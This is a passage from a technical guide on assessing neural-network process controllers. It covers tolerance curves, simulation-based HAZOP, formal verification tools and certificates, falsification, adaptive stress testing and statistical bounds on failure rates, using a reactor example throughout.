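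It works well for units that settle on their own. Suppose a heated tank settles at 40 °C with its heater off and at 80 °C with the heater fully on, and must stay below 95 °C. At 80 °C, the tank loses heat at least as fast as the heater can supply it, so no sequence of heater commands can take it higher. A reviewer can therefore approve any network for this tank as far as overheating is concerned. More generally, a linear system's reachable states are bounded if the system is stable and its inputs are bounded (*Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, 2021).

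The conclusion depends on two facts outside the network. The heater's maximum power must be limited physically or by separate equipment, and the tank must settle below 95 °C even in the worst plant conditions. For example, if the flow through the tank stops, the same heater may be able to boil the contents.

When the full output range is too wide to be safe, narrowing it may be enough. In a two-input example, Kafash and colleagues kept the system out of a dangerous region by reducing the range of one input by about 3 percent and the other by about 28 percent. In a real plant, how narrow to make the limits depends partly on how much performance the owners will give up.

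Narrower limits cannot make the example reactor safe. Kafash and colleagues note that the reachable states of an unstable linear system are unbounded. The real reactor would stop heating once it ran short of A, but only after passing 370 K. Even a range of 300 ± 0.1 K would delay the loss of control by only a minute or so, and would leave the network unable to correct any disturbance. The reactor needs a controller that responds correctly, so the safety analysis has to cover the controller's response.

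Many units fall between the tank and the reactor. The warehouse that Abdi and colleagues simulated can leave its permitted temperature range if its controller is bad enough, but in most conditions an operator would have plenty of time to notice. Engineers could accept the network for such a unit because the plant changes slowly and the alarm is reliable.

Lin and colleagues use a less drastic version. For each state, they replace the controller's output with a range certain to contain it and assume the worst value in that range occurs. Using the full actuator range gives the coarse argument again. A narrower range gives a stronger result but requires guaranteed bounds on the network's output.

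### Find thresholds by simulating the plant

Few plants have equations that reduce to one line, but engineers can still find the tolerances by simulating deviations of increasing size and recording where the outcome changes. Researchers have done this for conventional HAZOPs for years, and their methods apply to a network's outputs with little change.

Janošovský, Danko and colleagues (2019) linked a HAZOP program to Aspen HYSYS, a commercial process simulator, in *Development of a Software Tool for Hazard Identification Based on Process Simulation*. They observe that a simulation needs the size of a deviation as well as its name. For a propylene glycol reactor, "less cooling water" became hazardous at 34 percent below normal, when the temperature passed 97 °C and the mixture began to evaporate heavily.

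The same tool revealed a different kind of threshold in an ammonia plant. When the feed to the synthesis loop was at least 25 percent colder than intended, the reactor almost stopped producing. Returning the feed to its intended temperature did not restore production, and the plant would have needed a new start-up. Janošovský and colleagues found this by simulating the deviations in descending and then ascending order, which gave different results at the same temperature. A test that starts every run from normal conditions would not reveal this difference.

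Danko, Janošovský and colleagues (2018), in *Use of LOPA Concept to Support Automated Simulation-Based HAZOP Study*, simulated each deviation twice, once without the controller and once with it working. This separates the harm the disturbance causes from the harm the controller adds. They tested four deviations in propylene oxide flow, chosen because the reactor's stability changes at each one.

| Change in feed flow | With the controller working |
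|---|---|
| +30 percent | Temperature returns to its set point |
| +66 percent | Temperature returns to its set point |
| +120 percent | Controller causes short-term oscillations |
| −17 percent | Controller causes irreversible oscillations |

In their 2019 study, Danko and colleagues rated the smallest change the most dangerous, with a risk score of 24, compared with 6 for the 120 percent increase and 3 for the other two. Testing only the largest deviation in each direction is therefore unsafe, even with a conventional controller.

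The 2019 study also shows how to choose which deviation sizes to test. The researchers drew a map with feed flow on one axis and cooling water flow on the other, and marked the lines where the number or stability of the reactor's steady states changes. A disturbance moves the plant along one axis and the controller's response moves it along the other. If the response takes the plant across a line into an oscillating or unstable region, the controller is making things worse. An engineer could plot a network's responses on the same map and run most of the simulations near the lines.

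Engineers need a simulation that follows the plant over time to find durations, which a steady-state map does not give. Berdouzi and colleagues stress that it is useful to know how long a critical temperature or pressure takes to reach its threshold, particularly in batch reactors, which are never steady. For each of several error sizes, the engineer repeats the simulation, letting the error last longer each time before the fallback takes over, until the plant fails to recover. Each error size gives one point on a tolerance curve.

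Simulators can also give wrong results. In the propylene glycol study, the HYSYS solver could not find a solution in the region with several steady states, so it switched the reaction off and reported temperatures below freezing. A ten percent error in a threshold would be much harder to notice. *Dynamic simulation for process hazard analysis* (2024) tried the approach on the operator training simulator of a working catalytic cracking complex, and recommends that people with operating, safety and simulation experience first establish what the model can and cannot represent. Many plants already own such a simulator, so it is an inexpensive place to start, but its builders designed it for training and may have simplified the extreme conditions that a safety study needs.

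According to *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety*, most work that connects live plant models to HAZOP has not gone beyond concepts, prototypes or limited pilots.

### Several outputs at once

When several outputs are wrong at once, their effects on *z* add in a linear model. If the example network also set the feed flow, 10 percent more feed would raise *z* about as fast as coolant that is 1 K too warm. If the coolant is 5 K too warm and the feed is 20 percent too high, the combined error is equivalent to coolant that is about 7 K too warm, and the tolerance falls from 23 to 19 seconds.

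That assumes the fallback corrects both outputs. The fallback in the example sets only the coolant, so the high feed would continue after the switch and use up some of the cooling. The tolerance is then about 16 seconds. A fallback has to take over every output the network can move, or at least return any it does not control to safe values.

Timing errors combine less simply. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) gives an example in which two signals must stay close during a certain period. The requirement still holds with a delay of 12 steps if both signals shift together, but only 3 if they can shift by different amounts. Similarly, if feed and cooling both arrive late, the reactor may hardly be affected, but late cooling is dangerous if the feed is on time.

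Outside the linear range, the effects of separate deviations no longer add, so engineers have to simulate combinations. *Monte Carlo Based Framework to Support HAZOP Study* draws random sizes for several process deviations at once and sorts the results into safe and unsafe. Random sampling may miss rare, dangerous combinations. When the team knows which direction of each deviation pushes the plant towards a hazard, it should also simulate the deviations together in those directions at full size.

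### What breaks the reduction

Limiting the size and duration of errors is enough only if the plant recovers before each new error. In the linear model, coolant that is 10 K too warm for 10 seconds raises *z* to 4.5 K, and full cooling then takes about 20 seconds to bring *z* back to zero. If the same error returns after 5 seconds of cooling, the reactor can withstand it for about 6 seconds instead of the 15 seconds shown on the curve. A network that fails briefly but often therefore also needs a minimum time between errors.

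Some harm depends on the path the plant took, not where it ended. Repeated movements wear out a valve, and temperature swings can damage a catalyst, as Janošovský and colleagues note for the ammonia reactor. Neither kind of damage appears in *z*. The team can add a running total to the requirement, such as the distance the valve has travelled, and treat its limit like any other.

The curve also holds for only one condition of the plant. If fouling has cut the jacket's heat transfer by a tenth, only 4.4 K of cooling remains in reserve, and each degree removes less heat. The linear limit on *z* falls from 7.4 K to about 2.7 K. A network that still outputs 300 K would lose control of the reactor in about 11 seconds. Engineers should calculate the curve for the dirtiest jacket the plant is allowed to run with.

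## Compute guaranteed bounds on the network and on the plant it controls

A tolerance curve shows how large an error the plant can withstand and for how long, but not whether the trained network will ever make that error. Tests alone cannot rule it out, because a fault may lie between two tested states. Verification software calculates bounds that hold for every state in a region. Engineers can apply it to the network alone or to the network together with a model of the plant. Including the plant model lets them answer more of the worksheet's questions, but the results then depend on assumptions that the real plant may not meet.

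### Bounds on the network alone

The reactor's fallback controller, which cools by 2 K per degree above 350 K down to the 290 K limit, is simple enough to bound by hand. For a reactor at 350 K or hotter, a network with two hidden units can compute the same response:

*u* = 2 · ReLU(*x*) − 2 · ReLU(*x* − 1)

Here *x* is how far the reactor is above 350 K and *u* is how far the coolant is below 300 K, both in units of 5 K. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. As the reactor goes from 350 to 360 K, *x* goes from 0 to 2. The output *u* rises from 0 to 2 by 355 K and then stays at 2, so the coolant is always between 290 and 300 K.

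Interval propagation, the simplest bounding method, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each operation. The first term lies between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, so their difference lies between −2 and 4. These bounds are correct but much too wide. They allow coolant temperatures from 280 to 310 K, so they do not rule out the controller heating a reactor that is already too hot. The lower bound of −2 is too low because it combines the first term at *x* = 0 with the second term at *x* = 2, and *x* cannot have both values at once.

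Linear relaxation avoids much of this error by keeping track of *x*. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input *y* of a unit ranges from a negative number *a* to a positive number *b*, then

α · *y* ≤ ReLU(*y*) ≤ *b* · (*y* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

for any α between 0 and 1. The CROWN method starts at the network's output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. Both bounds are then linear functions of the measurements, and terms that depend on the same measurement can cancel.

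In the example, *x* is never negative, so ReLU(*x*) is simply *x*. The other unit's input, *x* − 1, ranges from −1 to 1, so ReLU(*x* − 1) is at most *x*/2. The output is therefore at least 2*x* − *x* = *x*, which is at least 0. The upper bound depends on α. With α = 0, the output is at most 2*x*, which reaches 4. With α = 1, it is at most 2*x* − 2(*x* − 1) = 2, so the bounds match the true range.

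In a larger network, usually no choice of lines gives exact bounds, so the software also has to split the region, a method called branch and bound. The software bounds the output over a box (a range for each measurement) and discards the box if the bound meets the requirement. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and tries again on each half. Splitting the example at *x* = 1 makes the linear bounds exact for any α, because the output is 2*x* below that point and 2 above it. Interval bounds are still loose after the same split, running from 0 to 4 in the upper half.

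The same method finds the fault in the valve controller described earlier, which shut off cooling at twenty degrees above set point. Between ten and twenty degrees, its output falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. Once the software splits the range at these points, the lower bound of 0 is exact, meaning the controller really does shut the valve.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a current tool, α,β-CROWN, does this for control problems. One bounding pass takes about as long as one gradient calculation in training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The tool can cut each box along its longest side, or along the input whose width and slope together contribute most to the uncertainty. It also searches for good values of α.

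### Which guide words a bound can settle

For "more" and "less", an engineer writes the error as a formula, such as the requested coolant temperature minus the highest safe coolant temperature, and bounds it over a box of plant states. α,β-CROWN accepts exponentials and products, so the formula can include the reaction rate.

Checking "reverse" means bounding the slope of the output. In the two-unit example, the slope is 2 up to 355 K and 0 above it, so the coolant never warms as the reactor heats up. The faulty valve controller fails the check because its slope is −0.1 per degree between ten and twenty degrees. To obtain slopes, Li and colleagues add the derivative calculation to the formula and bound the result as usual.

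Slopes also help with "other than" and "too fast". A network that responds to the concentration instead of the temperature has a temperature slope close to zero. If the temperature slope never exceeds 2 and the reactor temperature can change by at most 3 K between samples, the requested coolant temperature can change by at most 6 K.

"Late", "oscillating" and "applied too long" are different because they depend on what happens over several intervals. The fallback controller responds in the right direction at every temperature but can still lose control of the reactor if its output arrives too late, and no bound on the network alone would reveal this.

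### Closing the loop

To cover faults that develop over time, the software alternates between the network and the plant model. It first bounds the network's outputs over a set of starting states. Given those outputs and the permitted disturbances, it then computes a set containing every state the plant could enter during one sampling interval, including between samples. The states possible at the end of the interval become the starting set for the next one. If none of these sets contains a hazardous state, the controller is safe in the model for the time the calculation covers.

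The difficulty is that the calculated sets tend to swell. The example reactor shows why. Whether it escapes depends mainly on *z*, the combination of temperature and concentration used for the tolerance curve. If the coolant stays δ*T*c away from 300 K for one 5-second interval, the linear equation gives

*z*(next) = 1.266 · *z* + 0.196 · δ*T*c

Suppose a network lowers the coolant temperature by 2 K for each kelvin of *z*. Then *z*(next) is 0.873 · *z*, and every disturbance dies away. Given only that *z* is between −1 and 1 K, the software correctly calculates that the coolant is within 2 K of normal. But if it doesn't keep track of which coolant temperature belongs to which *z*, it must include the combination of the warmest coolant and the hottest reactor, and the calculated range for the next *z* becomes −1.66 to 1.66 K. This range grows by two thirds in each interval, while the true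 range shrinks. After four intervals, or 20 seconds, the calculated range extends past 7.4 K, the point of no return in the linear model, so the software fails to prove that a good controller is safe.

Splitting helps because each piece allows only a narrow range of outputs. If the software cuts the range of *z* into seven equal pieces, the coolant in the hottest piece is always at least 1.4 K below normal, and the calculated *z* stays below 0.99 K. But for a plant with six variables, cutting each range into seven would produce 117,649 boxes. Linear bounds work better here because they keep the coolant temperature as a function of *z*, which gives the factor of 0.873 without any splitting.

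The shape of the sets also affects how tight the bounds are. If a square set of states turns by 45 degrees as the plant runs, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area, and the software has to treat the empty corners as possible states. The box can grow this way again in every interval. Tools therefore use shapes that can tilt or bend, such as zonotopes (a centre point plus a sum of line segments in several directions) and Taylor models (polynomials with a small error range).

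Another remedy is to bound several intervals together without drawing a box after each one, as Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) describe in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. This gives tighter sets but takes more computing time, because each calculation is larger.

### What the tools can verify

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest recent comparison of these tools, a friendly competition in which CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV attempted twelve benchmarks on the same hardware. None of the benchmarks is a chemical process.

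| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All five tools verified it |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5 or 20 s | Five tools verified two controllers; four verified another |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | Three tools verified it |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the previous advisory | 10 s | Safe in three cases, unsafe in five |
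| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Four tools verified it |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | Two tools verified one controller; three found violations by the other |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Four tools found violations |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | Three tools verified it; immrax's result is unclear |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Two tools verified it |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool verified it |
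| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s | Five tools verified one controller; two verified another |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | One tool verified it, for a smaller set of starting states |

The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. The unicycle's controller, for example, has one layer of 500 neurons, and the quadrotor's has three layers of 64. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that verifying a network even without the plant is NP-complete, so the computation can grow exponentially in the worst case.

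Their result tables list only verified, falsified and unknown as verdicts, and do not show which of the unknown results were time-outs. Computing times varied widely between tools. CORA verified the quadrotor in 30 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. On the single pendulum, NNV split the starting states into 1,400 regions and took 99 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took less than one second.

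In most respects, these problems are easier than those of a process plant. Every benchmark except the cart-pole involves at most 50 control decisions, whereas controlling the example reactor takes 120 for ten minutes and 5,760 for an eight-hour shift. Twelve state variables is also few compared with the hundreds in a distillation column. The example reactor has only two, so its size should not be an obstacle. It probably behaves most like the inverted pendulums, which also move away from the desired state unless the controller keeps correcting them.

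The single pendulum also shows how much a proof depends on timing. Four tools modelled a network that updates its output every 0.05 seconds and verified it. Immrax modelled the same network as acting continuously and found a run that violated the requirement. A change to the sampling interval can therefore invalidate a proof even if nobody touches the network. (For attitude control, the competition report lists immrax's result as a violation in one place and a successful proof in another.)

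How a controller is trained makes a large difference to how easily it can be verified. The navigation benchmark has two networks of the same size, one trained on individual states and the other on sets of states. CORA took 423 seconds to verify the first and 2 seconds to verify the second. Li and colleagues report a smaller gain on a simulated quadrotor, where including the verifier's bounds in training made the controller five times faster to verify. An engineer who wants a proof should therefore decide this before training starts.

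Calculating from both ends of the run also saves work. Akinwande and colleagues calculate forwards from the starting states for most of the run and backwards from the hazardous states for the last few steps. The backward calculation finds every state that might lead to the hazard. If the forward sets never overlap the hazardous states or those earlier states, the controller is safe for the whole run. Proving that the plant reaches its goal instead requires a backward set that contains only states certain to lead to the goal.

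On the unicycle, this approach took 260 to 410 seconds for each requirement, while forward calculation alone took 1,160 to 2,930 seconds to settle both requirements. It was slower on the easy cart problem and gave mixed results on attitude control. It fits well with the rest of a safety study because the team already has a list of hazardous states to work back from. It will probably help mainly where forward calculation is already slow.

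### Guarantees without a time limit

A process plant may run for months, far longer than these step-by-step calculations can cover. An invariant set, which is a region that the plant never leaves once inside, can cover the whole run. The proof needs to cover only one interval, because if every state in the region leads to another state in the region, the same argument applies to every later interval.

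Engineers often define the region with a Lyapunov function *V*, which is zero at the desired state and positive elsewhere. Li and colleagues give a version that allows for disturbances. In simplified form, the condition is

*V*(next) ≤ (1 − κ) · *V*(now) + ν

where κ is the fraction of *V* that disappears in each interval and ν is the most that a disturbance can add. If this holds wherever *V* is at most ρ, and ν/κ is no larger than ρ, then *V* can never rise above ρ.

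For the example reactor, if *V* is the size of *z* and the controller is the network that lowers the coolant temperature by 2 K for each kelvin of *z*, κ is 0.127. If disturbances add at most 0.5 K to *z* per interval, ν/κ is 3.94 K, so in the linear model a reactor that starts with *z* within 4 K of zero stays within that range indefinitely. The 0.5 K allowance covers feed that is about 5 K too hot or 12 percent too rich in A, but not both at once.

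A trained network will not follow such a simple rule exactly, so the software has to check its output in every state of the region. On the hot side, the requirement is

coolant temperature ≤ 300 + 17.8 − 6.4 · *z*

with a matching limit on the cold side. At *z* = 4 K, the coolant must be no warmer than about 292 K, while below about 1.2 K any permitted temperature will do. The fallback controller fails this check because it reads only the reactor temperature. At 350 K and 0.59 mol/L, it leaves the coolant at 300 K when the requirement is below 293 K.

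In general, the engineer must check that *V* is positive away from the desired state, that it meets the inequality throughout the region, and that the next state stays within the area the software examined. Verifiers work on boxes, and the region where *V* is at most ρ is rarely a box. Li and colleagues therefore search a larger box and require each state in it either to meet the conditions or to lie outside the region.

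A complete proof for this reactor needs a limit on temperature as well as on *z*, and it has to use the full reactor equations. At 365 K and 0.24 mol/L, *z* is 3.7 K even though the reactor is only five degrees below the trip temperature.

A barrier function gives a weaker guarantee than a Lyapunov function but can be easier to find. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the proof shows that it never falls below zero. In a common version, its rate of change must be at least −α times its value for some positive α, so it can fall only slowly near the edge. This proves that the plant stays in the safe region, but not that it returns to its set point, which may be enough for a safety study. A filter can also use a barrier function to limit the controller while the plant runs.

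If the system is contracting at rate *c*, a suitably defined distance between any two runs of the plant shrinks at least as fast as exp(−*ct*). This guarantee is useful for plants that change products or set points, because it doesn't depend on one particular steady state.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and its contraction proof together. For a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. Much of the gain came from rearranging the contraction condition so that interval errors grow less. The proof needs a value no greater than zero. In a small example, one form of the condition gave bounds from −5.75 to 1.5, while an equivalent, rearranged form gave −5 to 0, so only the rearranged form succeeds. They also reduced the number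 of matrices to check from more than 10³⁰ to 1,024.

The result has two gaps that would matter in a process plant. Harapanahalli and colleagues do not prove that the quadrotor stays in the certified region, and in some of their simulations it left the region and then returned. Their method also does not limit the control inputs. In the example reactor, the coolant cannot go below 290 K, so a proof that relied on colder coolant would not hold in the states where the reactor needs that extra cooling.

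### A dosing controller with a proof

Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours and proved that, in their model, the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives. Feeding a reactant to a batch reactor in portions is a similar problem, because each portion must be small enough to keep the temperature peak that follows within a safe limit.

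The network has five inputs (drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. It has to meet one condition for every permitted input:

current concentration + peak rise from the next dose ≤ safe limit

The verifier Marabou checks this condition for the network. Separately, Sirman and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq to show that the condition is enough to keep the concentration under the limit for any number of doses. They argue that if doses are far enough apart for each one to peak, the concentration left by earlier doses is already falling when the next dose arrives. If the next dose stays under the limit on its own, the total does too, and the same applies to every later dose.

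This division of work would suit process control. The network check involves only simple inequalities, and the proof assistant handles the exponentials and the unlimited time horizon. The example reactor's limit on coolant temperature has a similar form.

A patient's drug level falls by itself, so giving no dose never causes an overdose. But the example reactor has no equivalent safe action, since even leaving the coolant unchanged can lead to a trip. The vancomycin proof covers only overdosing, so a network that gave almost no drug could satisfy it and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

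The model is a further weakness. It treats the body as a single well-mixed volume that absorbs the drug after the patient swallows it. But the gut absorbs very little vancomycin, so doctors normally give it by infusion for serious bloodstream infections. The training data also came from simulated patients. Even an error-free proof might therefore not apply to a real hospital ward.

### What a proof assumes about the plant

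Plant engineers can test a proof's assumptions by comparing the model's predictions with operating data. For the example reactor, they would calculate *z* from the measured temperature and concentration, predict its value 5 seconds ahead and subtract the prediction from the measured value. The proof allows a difference of up to 0.5 K.

| Assumption | How it might fail | What appears in the data |
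|---|---|---|
| The plant model is correct | Fouling cuts the jacket's heat transfer by a tenth | *z* is about 1 K above the prediction in every interval |
| Disturbances stay within their range | The feed arrives 8 K too hot | Differences of about 0.75 K that begin and end with the feed change |
| The sensors are accurate | The temperature transmitter reads 1 K low | It disagrees with another transmitter |
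| Outputs take effect on time | The coolant takes 10 seconds to respond | The measured coolant temperature lags behind the requested one |
| The verified network is the one running | The control computer uses a compressed copy | The same inputs give different outputs in the verified network |

A persistent difference in one direction suggests that the plant has changed, while a short one suggests an unusual disturbance. Fouling pushes the difference past the 0.5 K allowance long before the jacket would look seriously dirty, so this comparison could also show when the jacket needs cleaning.

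A sensor error is harder to detect by comparing predictions with measurements. If the transmitter reads 1 K low, the example network makes the coolant 2 K too warm, which adds about 0.4 K to *z* in each interval and uses most of the allowance. Yet the prediction and measurement differ by only about 0.3 K, because the same false reading affects both. A second transmitter is a much better check. The proof can also allow for the error by bounding the network's output over every reading the sensor might give in a given state and assuming the worst output, much as Lin and colleagues do.

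Even a clean reactor with perfect sensors departs from the linear model. At 354 K and 0.5 mol/L, *z* rises about 0.3 K more in one interval under the full equations than under the linear one. That leaves only 0.2 K of the allowance for real disturbances, which is the effect of feed about 2 K too hot. An engineer who uses the linear model has to include this error in ν.

Rounding is usually a smaller problem. A control computer that stores numbers in 32 bits can represent temperatures near 300 K to within about 0.00003 K, which hardly matters if the proof has a margin of a few tenths of a degree but can matter if it has none. Compressing the network's weights to 8 bits can change its outputs far more, so the compressed network needs its own proof.

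The verifier can also contain errors. In the vancomycin study, Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. Marabou also could not handle one kind of inequality correctly, so Sirman and colleagues had to replace the original condition with two stricter ones. One requires the network to give practically no drug when the concentration is within one percent of the limit. A reviewer should therefore compare the condition the software checked with the one in the safety requirement.

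### How to read an inconclusive result

α,β-CROWN first searches for a state that breaks the requirement. If it finds none, it calculates bounds for the whole region, and if these are too loose, it splits the region until it has a proof, finds a violation or runs out of time. Running out of time gives the result "unknown". This means that the bounds were too wide to decide, and it is weak evidence either way.

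When one tool gives an inconclusive result, another may succeed. CORA's result was inconclusive for one of the double-pendulum controllers, but CROWN-Reach verified that the controller was safe in 67 seconds and JuliaReach did so in 40 minutes. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach was the tool with the inconclusive result.

Verification may also succeed on a smaller region. JuliaReach could not verify the full docking problem, but it could with half the range of starting speeds. In a process plant, engineers could make the smaller region the operating envelope and let the fallback controller handle everything outside it. This is useful only if the region is large enough to run the plant in. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only with each starting range cut to a hundredth of its original width, which would be far too narrow for most plants.

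When CORA finds a simulated run that breaks the requirement, it recalculates that run with guaranteed bounds, because ordinary simulations contain numerical errors. The violation is then certain in the model, and the engineers should run the same case in their best simulator. But if the software finds a state where a Lyapunov function fails to decrease, the controller may still be safe, and a different function may prove it.

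The unresolved boxes are worth keeping because they show where the bounds are weakest. Engineers can exclude boxes that lie in states the plant cannot enter, such as a hot reactor full of unreacted feed just after a shutdown, if they can justify doing so. For boxes near a hazardous state inside the envelope, they can retrain the network with the verifier's bounds or narrow its output limits there. Any states still unresolved after that are unproved, and the team has to examine them by directed search or sampling.

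## Search and sample where no guarantee can be computed

Engineers may simulate the unproved part of the operating envelope to find a run that ends in a hazard or to estimate how often such runs would occur, and these two jobs need different simulations. A search favours conditions that are likely to lead to a hazard, so the share of its runs that fail does not show how often the plant would fail. An estimate needs random runs in which each condition is as common as it is in the plant, and such runs seldom come near a rare failure.

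### Search for a failing run

Falsification is a directed search in simulation for a run that violates a safety requirement. The search minimises the robustness value, the margin by which a run meets the requirement, and succeeds when the value falls below zero. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that this value is generally neither smooth nor convex, so most tools use optimisers that don't need gradients.

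Take the example reactor under the network that lowers the coolant by 2 K for each kelvin of *z*, the combined measure of temperature and concentration. The requirement is that *z* stays below 5.2 K for ten minutes, so the robustness is 1 minus the highest *z* divided by 5.2. The feed may be up to 2 K hotter or colder than normal and up to 3 percent richer or leaner in A. The temperature transmitter may drift by up to 1 K over the first five minutes. The search then repeats a loop:

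1. Choose a value for each disturbance.
2. Simulate the network and the reactor for ten minutes.
3. Calculate the robustness.
4. Keep the change if the robustness fell, and otherwise try another.
5. Stop at a negative value, or when the simulation budget runs out.

In the linear model, a search might go like this:

| Run | Feed temperature | Feed concentration | Transmitter | Highest *z* | Robustness |
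|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 K hot | Normal | Correct | 1.5 K | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 K hot | 3% lean | Correct | 0.5 K | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2 K hot | 3% rich | Correct | 2.4 K | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2 K hot | 3% rich | Drifts to 0.5 K low | 4.0 K | 0.23 |
| 5 | 2 K hot | 3% rich | Drifts to 1 K low | 5.5 K | −0.07 |

No single disturbance or pair of disturbances causes the failure. The full equations leave a smaller margin before failure, so a real search would use them. If each disturbance were equally likely to take any value in its range, about one random run in 5,400 would fail, so a batch of 1,000 would miss the failure about five times out of six.

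Guided search is not always better than random sampling. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 falsification competition, in which tools generally had ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. One requirement was that a simulated car stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. Random sampling never found a violation, while the tool ForeSee found violations in eight trials. Another requirement limits the car's speed in the first eight seconds if the engine runs slowly. Random sampling found violations in all ten trials, while the tool ARIsTEO found none.

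ARIsTEO searches a fast approximation of the simulator and then checks each suspected failure on the original simulator. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) also searches a learned model. Searching an approximation saves time when one plant simulation takes hours, but it can miss failures that the approximation does not reproduce. A new tool, GLLMPro, uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs and simulates each valid proposal.

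The competition problem closest to a process plant is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which has internal memory. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018), a local search reduced the robustness from 0.206 to 0.0003 but found no violation, and it also failed from two other starting points. But in a comparison of four search methods on the condenser, two reached slightly negative robustness on average, so violations did exist.

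Even 100,000 simulations without a failure give no upper limit on the chance of failure unless the engineers drew them at random from the plant's conditions. An optimiser's runs are not a random sample, and the search can settle in a local minimum and miss a lower one nearby.

### Look for the most likely failure

A failing run may need a combination of disturbances that the plant will never see. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treats this as a reinforcement learning problem in which a second learner plays against the controller. At each time step, the learner chooses a disturbance and the simulator advances the plant. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes what the simulator returns, which is the likelihood of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. A typical total reward is

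*R* = Σ log *p*(disturbance at each step) − α, with α charged only if the run ends without a failure

*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) adds an optional term that ranks runs without a failure, for example by how close they came to one. According to *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), the learner needs only four simulator functions, which load a state, advance one step, check whether the run has ended, and check whether it has failed. The learner can therefore work with a commercial plant simulator whose equations are hidden.

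Suppose the reactor's disturbances stay constant during a run and follow independent normal distributions, with standard deviations of 1 K for feed temperature, 1.5 percent for feed concentration and 0.5 K for transmitter error. In the linear model's most likely failure, the feed is 1.2 K too hot and 1.2 percent too rich, and the transmitter reads 1.3 K low. This failure is about six times as likely as the one in run 5. Three quarters of the rise in *z* comes from the transmitter error, which suggests a more accurate transmitter as a remedy.

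Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a learner searching for failures but rewarded for likely disturbances may choose only those disturbances and never reach a failure. In their simulation of a self-driving car and a pedestrian, Go-Explore, a method built for hard exploration problems, found failures that other reinforcement learning methods missed.

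Lee also describes a version that searches for cases where one system fails and another does not. Lee applied it to aircraft collision avoidance, but a process plant could use it to find disturbances that the fallback controller can handle and the network cannot. Those cases are the clearest evidence that the network has added a hazard.

### What a series of successes proves

To estimate how often the controller fails, engineers draw each run's conditions at random. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *N* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5 percent:

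(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/*N*. Regardless of how many variables the plant has, showing a failure chance below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs without a failure, and showing a chance below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956.

Each whole run counts as one test. A ten-minute run of the reactor contains 120 control decisions, but these are not independent tests, because each decision affects the next. *PC-Gym* similarly defines the probability of a violation over the whole run. If each decision had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation, up to 11 percent of runs could contain a violation.

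If some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson limit replaces 3/*N*. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*N* and two raise it to 6.3/*N*. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) used this limit for learned batch controllers.

Other papers, including *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018), use Hoeffding's inequality. In the form given by *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), the true success rate over *N* sampled runs is at least the observed rate minus √(ln(2/δ)/(2*N*)), with confidence 1 − δ. This bound is valid but needs many runs when failures are rare. At 95 percent confidence, it takes about 1.8 million runs without a failure to show a failure chance below 1 in 1,000. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) uses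 the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives a tighter bound when the results vary little. In its usual form, it needs about 8,600 runs without a failure to show the same thing.

Retesting can invalidate any of these limits. A network with a true failure chance of 1 in 1,000 passes the 2,995-run test about 5 percent of the time. If engineers keep retraining and each new network is just as bad, the chance that at least one passes within 14 attempts is just over 50 percent. To prevent this, engineers can set the number of attempts beforehand, divide the permitted 5 percent chance of a false pass among them, and draw new runs for each attempt.

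### Scenario bounds

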